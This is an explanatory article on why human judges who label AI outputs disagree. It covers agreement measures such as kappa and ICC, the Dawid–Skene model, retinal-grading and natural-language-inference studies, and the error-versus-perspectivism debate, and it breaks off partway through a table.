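# Which tasks make human overseers disagree about quality, and how oversight should respond

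## How disagreement between judges is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A judge might pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a summary from 0 to 10, or mark a comment as toxic or harmless. An overseer is a person whose judgments are used to train, test or check an AI system. Overseers often disagree, and two competent people can read the same pair of answers and choose differently. The developer usually wants one label per item (the answer, image or comment being judged), so someone has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

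How often judges disagree depends on the task type, meaning the question they answer about every item in a batch. People nearly always agree when they count the words in a document, but often disagree when they rate how offensive jokes are. Researchers sometimes call a task crisp if it has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Finding out what makes a task fuzzy requires a way to measure disagreement, and the usual measures are easy to misread.

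### From votes to a reward model

Most training on human preferences starts with comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, the answer that the judge preferred and the answer that the judge rejected. From many such records the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The usual link between numbers and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

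P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. When two options have equal rewards, a judge is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the predicted odds.

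Suppose seven of ten judges prefer A. The gap that best fits their votes is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The fit would give the same 0.85 whether all ten judges leaned mildly towards A or seven were certain of A and three were certain of B. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the three votes for B are discarded and training pushes the gap upward as though A had won unanimously. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Diverging Preferences* to the assumption behind this practice, that disagreement is simple noise around one true preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that judges vote under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

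Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, rely on the same kind of merging. So do tests of AI judges, which are models that rate in place of people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators collect several human ratings per item and combine them into one "gold" label, even where the criteria allow more than one correct rating. The choice of label can change the results. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024), several people labeled the same commonsense questions, and variation in the labels shifted ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent, and that of human test-takers by almost 10 percent in some cases.

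### Item, task and judge

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language tasks, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace this disagreement to the item, the design of the task, and the judge.

An item can split judges because its wording is ambiguous or because context is missing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give an example from a classifier meant to distinguish evaluative religious speech from factual speech. They expect everyone to mark "Easter is a Christian holiday" as factual and a claim about which religions are most peaceful as evaluative. They don't expect the same agreement on a remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!" The judges and the question are the same in all three cases, so the difference in agreement comes from the sentences themselves.

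Task design covers everything the organiser controls, including the instructions, rating scale, screen layout, item order and session length. If the guidelines are vague, even careful people can answer different questions without noticing.

Some judges are consistently more lenient than others, and in some tasks judges' backgrounds affect how they interpret the material. Judges are also inconsistent. A survey by Xu and Jurgens cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The survey therefore separates systematic variation, which would recur if the same people repeated the work, from random variation, which would not.

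Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that the three sources interact. Whether an item is ambiguous depends on the question being asked about it. The same text can be clear when the question is whether it mentions a religion and ambiguous when the question is whether it is hostile to religion.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two judges give the same label. Its complement, the disagreement rate, is ambiguous when there are more than two judges. If every judge independently departs from the usual verdict on 10% of items, any two judges disagree 18% of the time. With five such judges, about 41% of items draw at least one dissent. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it counts pairs of judges or items.

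Percentage agreement also ignores luck. Two judges who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

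Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each label. Two judges who each approve 80% of answers would, by chance, both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80 of 100 answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If they agree equally often but each approves half the answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6.

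| Each judge approves | Both approve | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80 of 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 68% | 0.375 |
| 90 of 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

Kappa falls because the judges agree less often on which answers to reject. In the top row, when one judge rejects an answer, the other also rejects it in 40 cases out of 50. In the middle row that happens in 10 cases out of 20, and in the bottom row it never happens. A developer who relies on these judges to catch bad answers should worry about the bottom row, even though the judges agree on 80% of the answers.

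Real data can be even more lopsided. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because almost everything fell into the class "correct". With so few cases outside that class, the experts had little opportunity to show that they agreed, so the low kappa doesn't mean they judged badly. Statisticians have proposed alternatives that are more stable when one label dominates, such as Gwet's AC1. An older coefficient, Bennett's S, assumes that all labels are equally likely, so it gives 0.6 for every row of the table above. Researchers can therefore report higher agreement from the same labels by choosing a different coefficient.

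When one verdict is rare, high agreement between judges may be little better than chance, so the base rate (how common each verdict is) matters a great deal. In *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of real freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three people judge whether an AI agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's, and took the majority vote. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects. If each judge passed 3% of the work, chance alone would yield 94.2% agreement, and kappa would be near zero. If each passed 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be about 0.41, which is respectable. The problem fades as agents improve. If judges passed 40% of the projects, chance agreement would be only 52%.

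Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. Fleiss' kappa can be used for more than two, as can Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing labels. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it counts scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

### Scores, spread and noise

When judges give numerical scores, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of all variation in scores that comes from one source, usually real differences between the items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write each score as a sum:

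score = overall average + item effect + judge effect + remainder

If the item effects have a variance of 6, the judge effects a variance of 1, and the remainder a variance of 3, the ICC for a single judge is 6 / (6 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. Averaging the scores of twelve judges divides the variance of the judge effects and the remainder by twelve but leaves the variance of the item effects unchanged. The ICC of the average is therefore about 0.95, even though the individual judges are no more reliable. A published ICC can describe either a single judge or the mean of a panel, and readers who miss the difference may compare one panel's average with another study's single judge.

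The ICC also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If the same judges score answers that are all about equally good, so that the item variance drops from 6 to 1, the single-judge ICC falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Pooling unlike tasks raises the ICC. Li and colleagues found an ICC of 0.944 for a panel of six AI judges across six benchmarks combined, but only 0.573 on the summaries and 0.632 on the open-ended questions.

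Kappa and the ICC describe a whole batch of items. To find out which items divided the judges, a researcher can compute the entropy of the labels on each one. If p is the share of judges who chose a given label, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the labels. A unanimous item scores 0, an 80–20 split scores 0.72 and an even split between two labels scores 1. An even split among three labels scores 1.58, so the maximum rises with the number of options. Entropy also doesn't reflect how far apart the labels are. An even split between 4 and 5 stars scores the same as an even split between 1 and 5.

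*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses a different vocabulary, which divides unwanted variation in professional judgment by how it arises. Suppose Ana scores two answers 8 and 6, while Ben scores them 5 and 3. They see the same difference in quality, but Ben is stricter, which is level noise. Carla scores the answers 6 and 8. Her average matches Ana's, but she reacts differently from Ana to each answer, which is pattern noise. If Ana rescores the first answer on Friday, when she is tired, and gives it a 7, that is occasion noise.

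*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram because he once missed a diagnosis in a farmer. This habit is a stable pattern. If the same doctor is running late and tells the next patient that the pain is a muscle strain, that judgment is due to the circumstances of that occasion.

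These categories correspond to terms in the sum that defines the ICC. The judge effect is level noise, and the remainder contains both pattern and occasion noise. Separating those two requires the same judges to score the same items more than once, which costs money and which few studies do.

Studies that use the same names may also use different formulas. Kejriwal and colleagues compute level noise in the ordinary way, as the spread of the judges' averages, but they replace the book's pattern noise with their own measure. They calculate how much the labels vary within each question, then take the spread of those values across questions. A benchmark would score zero on this measure if its judges split exactly in half on every question.

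### What a finer scale does

A finer rating scale can reveal differences of opinion that a coarser one hides. Suppose two judges think an answer deserves 68 and 74 out of 100. They disagree on a 100-point scale, but both give it a 7 when asked for a whole number out of 10, and both pass it when the question is pass or fail. Xu and Jurgens report this effect from earlier work, in which detailed ratings varied more than the same ratings reduced to two categories. In the Remote Labor Index, agreement was 94.4% on pass or fail and 56.9% on a judgment with three possible outcomes.

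The 56.9% agreement may well reflect better judging than the 94.4% agreement. Guessing among three equally likely outcomes would produce 33% agreement, so 56.9% corresponds to a chance-corrected score of about 0.35. The chance-corrected score for the 94.4% agreement could be close to zero.

In a study by Li and colleagues, twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the panel's ICC hardly changed: 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. This is partly because the ICC measures disagreement relative to the spread of the scores, and a wider scale increases both. But the students could also give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on every scale, so the experiment varied only the range of numbers and did not test whether coarser steps affect agreement. These ICCs are also for the average of twelve people's scores. For a single judge they would be roughly 0.65, 0.57 and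 0.63, which vary more between scales.

For these reasons, ranking fields by their agreement scores is close to meaningless. Radiologists who rarely see a tumour could have a kappa of 0.4 and moderators who remove half of what they read a kappa of 0.6, even if both groups are equally consistent. James warns that scores are not always comparable across metrics, and that the customary labels for ranges of kappa ("moderate", "substantial") have no universally accepted thresholds. The useful comparisons are those in which the same judges use the same scale on two kinds of item, or in which the study reports base rates so that readers can redo the calculation.

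### Whether a verdict is right, whether a split was foreseeable, and why it happened

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that wrote rules for classifying television programmes by their violence. The rules were strict enough for coders to apply almost identically, but the measure was useless because it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. James notes that tight deadlines can have a similar effect, because hurried people fall back on the same shallow cues. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in original preference labels into later benchmarks, whose builders had treated those labels as correct.

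Predicting which items judges will disagree on is a different problem from explaining their disagreement afterwards. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied doctors who checked AI answers to health questions against written criteria. It found that gaps in the available information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. This effect is far too strong to be due to chance, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Surface features of the text predicted disagreement poorly, with an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random item on which competent judges disagree above a random item on which they agree, and guessing scores 0.5. A factor can therefore have a well-established influence on disagreement and still be of little help in choosing which items to send to a second judge.

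Votes alone rarely show why judges are split. Suppose half choose answer A and half choose B. They may all be guessing, they may form two camps that are each certain, or they may all consider the answers equally good and pick one because the form has no third option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous one-off votes look identical in all three situations, however many the developer collects. Asking the same judges again distinguishes the camps, whose members repeat their choice, from judges who are guessing or see a tie, who contradict themselves half the time. Adding a "no preference" button separates the last two groups, since only those who see a tie will press it.

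The proof also shows how to estimate the disagreement due to lasting differences between people: it is the rate at which judges contradict each other minus the rate at which they contradict themselves. If different judges disagree on 30% of items and each judge reverses his own verdict on 25%, lasting differences account for five of the 30 percentage points. This assumes that judges answer afresh the second time. Judges who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, so how well the method works with real judges is still unknown.

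The literature offers three competing explanations for why judges disagree. The first is that disagreement is mostly error, which clearer rules and more careful judges would remove. The second, perspectivism, is that disagreement mostly reflects real differences in how people read and what they value, and that merging the votes destroys information. The third is that most disagreement is specific to the single item, so knowing the judge and the task type does little to predict where judges will next disagree.

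## The view that disagreement is mostly error

If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get 14 and 15, at least one of them has miscounted. People who think disagreement is mostly error apply the same reasoning to harder tasks, such as grading a medical image or checking whether a statement follows from a passage. In their view, a correct answer exists, and judges miss it because their attention slips, the rules are unclear, or they lack the skill.

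Kraus and Kroll accept this account for some kinds of task. They recommend that organisers write instructions that people can apply the same way in every session, train judges with practice rounds, and keep tasks short enough to prevent fatigue. They also recommend running a small pilot and examining the disagreements it produces to see whether a clearer rule would settle them.

This view can hold even if individual judges are unreliable. If judges make different mistakes, a researcher who knows how each one tends to err can often work out the right answer from their conflicting votes.

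### Recovering a hidden true label

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate those tendencies without an answer key. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things, and nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their model rests on these assumptions:

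- Each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each label has a base rate, such as 20% toxic and 80% harmless.
- Each judge has an error table, which gives the chance of every possible verdict for every true label. The table captures a judge's bias as well as his accuracy.
- Among items with the same true label, one judge's mistakes are independent of another's.

The probability of each possible true label then follows from Bayes' rule:

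P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ base rate of k × P(first judge's vote if k) × P(second judge's vote if k) × …

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a numerical example with two unnamed categories. Suppose the categories are "toxic" and "harmless", 20% of comments are toxic, and three judges vote on one comment.

| Judge | Says "toxic" if the comment is toxic | Says "toxic" if it is harmless | Vote |
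|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 75% | 40% | toxic |
| Elsa | 65% | 30% | toxic |
| Farid | 90% | 20% | harmless |

For "toxic" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "harmless" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each by their sum gives an 11% chance that the comment is toxic and an 89% chance that it is harmless, although the vote was two to one for toxic. Dev and Elsa often flag harmless comments, so their votes are weak evidence. Farid rarely misses a toxic comment, so his "harmless" vote is strong evidence. Even if half of all comments were toxic, this one would have only a 34% chance of being toxic.

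In practice nobody knows the error tables at the start, so the method alternates between two estimates. The researcher begins with a rough probability that each comment is toxic, such as the share of judges who called it toxic, and uses these probabilities to estimate the base rate and the tables. If the probabilities for 1,000 comments add up to 200, the base rate is 20%. If the probabilities for the comments Dev flagged add up to 150, his estimated chance of flagging a toxic comment is 150/200, or 75%. The researcher then uses these estimates to recalculate each comment's probability, as in the example above, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Dawid and Skene called this a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says the method has an advantage over majority voting when judges have different error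 patterns.

The procedure can work with three judges, even though it looks circular, because their votes supply as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Three judges choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates per judge. With two judges, there are five unknowns and only three numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three judges are enough if their votes carry some information and their errors are independent, but notes that the alternating procedure may not reach the best fit.

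Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, a task on which trained judges had often agreed poorly. They collected labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence, for 45 words, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. For most sentences the model gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which the trained judges' agreement was low. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the right answer can't be found. But the model's probabilities depend on the assumptions that one right sense exists and that judges err independently, and the second assumption often fails. In one project they mention, judges marking names in text tended to overlook the same hard-to-recognise names. When most judges make the same mistake, the model is likely to give it as the right answer.

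### What adjudication found in retinal images

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors use photographs to grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny, easily overlooked bulge in a vessel. The task fits the view that disagreement is mostly error well, since a microaneurysm is either present or not and the scale has written definitions.

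*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google study in which three retina specialists each graded 1,813 usable images alone, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached consensus. The majority vote of their first grades matched the final grades closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Yet it missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (11.9%), and in 22 of those 25 the majority grade was no retinopathy. Kappa was still high because the two sets of grades matched on 1,700 images and most of the other 113 differed by a single step. Adjudication raised the grade on 97 of the 113 and lowered it on 16, so the specialists had mostly erred by grading too low, which adding more graders to the vote would not necessarily correct.

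The study's figures on causes come from a different comparison. Three ophthalmologists, none of them on the specialists' panel, graded the same images, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193. A retina specialist reviewed each difference and assigned a likely reason:

- In 36% of cases the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, which usually made their grade too low.
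- In 20% the question was whether a mark was damage or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Here their grade was usually too high.
- In 16% the question was whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. With no other findings, that decides between a mild and a moderate grade.

Most of these are ordinary mistakes, and a colleague can point to the spot on the image. Another dispute arose because some specialists used a different limit from the protocol's. They referred patients for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, if fatty deposits lay within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol set the limit at one (a disc diameter is the width of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye). Adjudication exposed the discrepancy, and the specialists reassessed the affected images by the protocol.

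Nobody had misread an image in that case. Krause and colleagues used the two-diameter limit for another set of images in the same study, so a deposit at one and a half diameters counted in one set and not in the other. The specialists also found the severity scale unclear in places, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and settled many of these questions by agreeing on more precise definitions. During adjudication, they therefore both found microaneurysms that people had overlooked and chose boundaries that the written scale had left open. Another panel would presumably find the same microaneurysms but might draw the boundaries elsewhere. Krause and colleagues list a comparison of different panels as future work.

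Clear rules and training don't guarantee consistency even here. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues gave 13 graders in Thailand's national screening programme the same protocol and software, and a tutorial. Individual graders still caught between 41% and 95% of moderate or worse cases. Each grader saw only images from his or her own region, so differences between the images could explain part of that range. They probably don't explain most of it, because Google's algorithm caught between 89% and 99% in every region. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between the graders and the algorithm, they described most of the cases as fairly ambiguous. The adjudicators tended to choose the more serious grade because the setting was screening. That is a policy about which mistake is worse, and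 examining the retina can't determine it.

### Mistakes that judges take back

When judges settle disagreements face to face, it is hard to tell whether someone who changes an answer has noticed a mistake or given in. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had judges reconsider their answers in private. Four judges read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label.

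At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason. They counted all other labels as genuine variation, even when one item had several.

In one passage, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and in the sentence paired with it, preprints can cost as much as $5. One judge called this a contradiction. On review, that judge rejected the reason because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum, so the label counted as an error. Two of the other judges accepted the same reason.

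By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Error thus accounts for about a third of the labels beyond the first on each item. If the other judges decide which reasons stand, the average falls to 1.28 labels and agreement reaches 0.69, though agreement is bound to improve when judges remove reasons they don't share. These proportions probably don't hold for ordinary text, because the items came from a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier judges had disagreed.

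Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data and concluded that a separate truth for each judge describes them better than a shared one. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but the odds that the person who gave the label later rejected it were only 0.68 times as high, so people who split on an ambiguous item tended to stand by their own reading. The ninefold figure is partly circular, since the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous items. Their other evidence, a model of who accepted whose reasons, is mixed. The variance between items was 0.94, and the variance from particular pairings of people was only 0.23. The largest component, 1.16, was how readily each person accepted reasons in general, which could be plain leniency. The data cover only four judges and one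 task, so the question remains open.

A simpler test is to ask people the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers 50 items from each of four language tasks, then gave them the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed everything.

| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with another person | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
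| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

People contradicted themselves on about 26% of items and disagreed with each other on about 33%. If we subtract the first rate from the second, as Saravanan and colleagues proposed, lasting differences between people account for only 7.5 of those 33 percentage points. The gap between the two rates was widest for a question about logic and small for the question about offence, where one might expect stable personal views to matter most.

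Judges' self-contradiction is good evidence against treating every split as a clash of perspectives. It is weaker evidence of error, because careful judges also contradict themselves on items they find ambiguous. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers sort items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but the two agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their categories didn't explain which items drew consistent answers. The sample was also small, the items came from those with high disagreement in the original data, and some of the crowdworkers may have been careless. Still, experts contradict themselves too, and researchers commonly assume that they don't. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported how often judges agreed with themselves.

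### What the view predicts and where it breaks down

If disagreement is mostly error, then clearer rules, training and adjudication should reduce it, especially on perceptual tasks with a fixed standard, where one judge can point out what another missed. Separate panels should also reach the same answers. If they don't, adjudication has produced agreement without finding the truth. The retinal studies support the prediction that adjudication reduces disagreement, but they didn't compare judges before and after training or test whether separate panels converge. Raghu and colleagues predicted doctors' disagreement from retinal images, which also fits the view if some images are harder to read.

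Later versions of Dawid and Skene's model allow some items to be harder than others. In one called GLAD, the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × easiness)). A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time if the easiness is 0.2. The model can describe a contested item as hard, but it still assumes that the item has a right answer.

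For some questions, it is wrong to assume that disagreement is error. Kraus and Kroll argue that judging whether a text is sexist, for example, requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so there is no single correct label to find. A stricter rule may make judges agree, but only by replacing the question with a narrower one.

Dawid and Skene's model gives no warning when this happens. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted it to DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that dozens of people, and in one part more than a hundred, had rated for safety. In the fitted error tables, judges called a truly safe conversation safe only 50% to 61% of the time, and a truly unsafe one unsafe 78% to 83% of the time. Taken literally, these figures mean the judges could barely recognise a safe conversation. More likely, they had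 different ideas of what is safe, which the model can represent only as error.

The model also turns divided opinion into near-certainty. Suppose that 100 judges each correctly label 55% of safe conversations and 80% of unsafe ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. If 60 judges call a conversation unsafe, the formula gives a 99.7% chance that it is safe. If 70 do, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that it is unsafe. Ten votes reverse the answer, and neither result shows a developer that at least 30 judges disagreed with it. One fix is to keep estimating each judge's competence but drop the assumption that each conversation has a single true label. Xu and Jurgens's NUTMEG model does this by inferring a separate label for each demographic group.

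## The view that disagreement reflects real differences in reading and values

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that a sentence can have more than one reasonable label. In one example, a medical sentence reports that gadolinium agents used for patients with severe kidney failure show signs of a disease, nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Judges had to name the relation between the drug and the disease, and some chose "cause" while others chose "side effect". By definition, a cause is enough to bring the disease about, while a side effect is only a possibility. The sentence doesn't make clear which one applies, and most experts couldn't tell either.

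If disagreement reflects real differences in reading and values, the spread of judgments is worth keeping. Judges all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses the relation "treats". They split over a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics ran short, which only hints that antibiotics work. If "treats" narrowly won the second vote, a majority label would make the two sentences look equally clear. Aroyo and Welty instead give each sentence a clarity score, so that clearer sentences count for more in training. The score is the largest vote count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Fifteen unanimous votes score 1, a 10–5 split scores 0.89, and an even three-way split scores 0.58.

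Stricter guidelines would make judges agree, but Aroyo and Welty think this often wouldn't improve the labels. One rulebook required judges to assume that geographic relations never change. Judges therefore had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital, even though the sentence was about her leaving it to escape the chaos there.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is much harder to accept. Whether a retina has a microaneurysm doesn't depend on how people vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a more modest claim. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and "error" for things like lapses of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all hold. On her account, a single label works well for whether an image contains a bird but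 badly for whether a comment is toxic.

Perspectivism applies this view to how data is handled. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version, in which organisers collect many verdicts but may still merge them, from a strong version, in which they keep every verdict through training and testing. To show how poorly a majority can represent people, they cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. This isn't strong evidence for their view, because 13 radiologists who each misread a tenth of the images would produce much the same result.

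### Unclear texts and different values

Writers on this subject often confuse the claim that a text supports several readings with the claim that people hold different values. Two judges with identical tastes may disagree about whether a review that says "The service was unbelievable" is praise, but they will agree once the reviewer explains what he meant. Two other judges may understand a joke about a religion in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive, and explaining the joke won't change that. The developer needs a clearer item or more context in the first case, but in the second has to decide whose values the system should follow.

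Vote counts alone don't show whether a split comes from a flawed task or from real differences between judges. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) separates ambiguity from subjectivity and warns against the circular argument of inferring that a task is subjective because judges split, then explaining the split by the task's subjectivity. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that a better task design would reduce from disagreement that follows judges' partisanship, race or gender. The claim that disagreement reflects values matters most for preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects that the major public preference datasets use one judge per item or a single consensus label, which risks losing the variety of values they could have recorded.

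A statistical model doesn't automatically keep the two apart. Chew and colleagues write the separate truth that their model gives each judge as a sum:

judge's own truth = shared interpretation of the item + judge's stable departure from it

The recorded label also reflects ordinary unreliability. But the departure covers how a judge "interprets or evaluates" the item, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't show whether the judge read the item unusually or had unusual values. One way to find out would be to spell out the intended reading and check whether the judges still disagree.

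### Splits where politics and taste shouldn't matter

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used natural language inference, a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). It is a good test of the claim about readings because annotators' politics should have little effect on their judgments.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each pair of sentences on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if everyone perceives the same truth with some noise, the ratings should form a single hump around it, and the hump should be wider for harder pairs. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a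 single hump and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings.

One peak was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. But about 20% had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict ratings that weren't used to fit the model. In one such pair, people differed over whether swatting something has to be forceful. The researchers didn't select pairs for being contested, so 20% is a reasonable rough estimate for data of this kind. The usual assumption of one answer per item worked fairly well for the other pairs.

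Raters disagreed more when they had more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two single words, then two sentences, then a whole paragraph with a sentence, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that the two were incompatible. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could raise the variance too. But tiredness shouldn't create separate humps in the ratings, and the evidence for those was stronger with sentences than with words, though it didn't clearly grow further with paragraphs.

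ChaosNLI is a larger dataset of contested items, with more judges for each. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 ordinary inference items whose original five judges had split three to two or three to one to one. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute."

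| Verdict | Votes |
|---|---|
| Follows | 50 |
| Neither | 50 |
| Contradicts | 0 |

Someone who pictures a skydiver will answer "follows", because a person under an open parachute is coming down and the parachute makes that safe. Someone who pictures a paraglider will answer "neither", because a paraglider may be climbing and isn't escaping from anything. The original five judges voted three to two for "follows", which became the official answer.

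To see whether such splits would recur, Nie and colleagues recruited a separate panel to label samples of 200 items, again with 100 labels per item. The two panels' labels had very similar spreads. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the spreads were 0.06 apart for items based on image captions and 0.07 apart for items from more varied texts. Guessing that each item's labels split evenly among the three options would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30. The most popular label was less stable, and differed between the panels on 6% of the caption items and 14% of the others. When two answers are nearly tied, a few votes can change which is more popular without changing the spread much.

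This is good evidence that the spread is a property of the item, but weaker evidence that people hold firm readings. If every judge had decided about the parachute by tossing a coin, a second panel would also split about evenly, as Saravanan and colleagues' proof implies. Researchers had to look beyond the votes to learn what the judges were thinking.

### What divides the readers

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories under three headings. These examples, one from each heading, each have 100 votes from ChaosNLI.

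| Source of the split | Premise | Hypothesis | Follows / neither / contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | A speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
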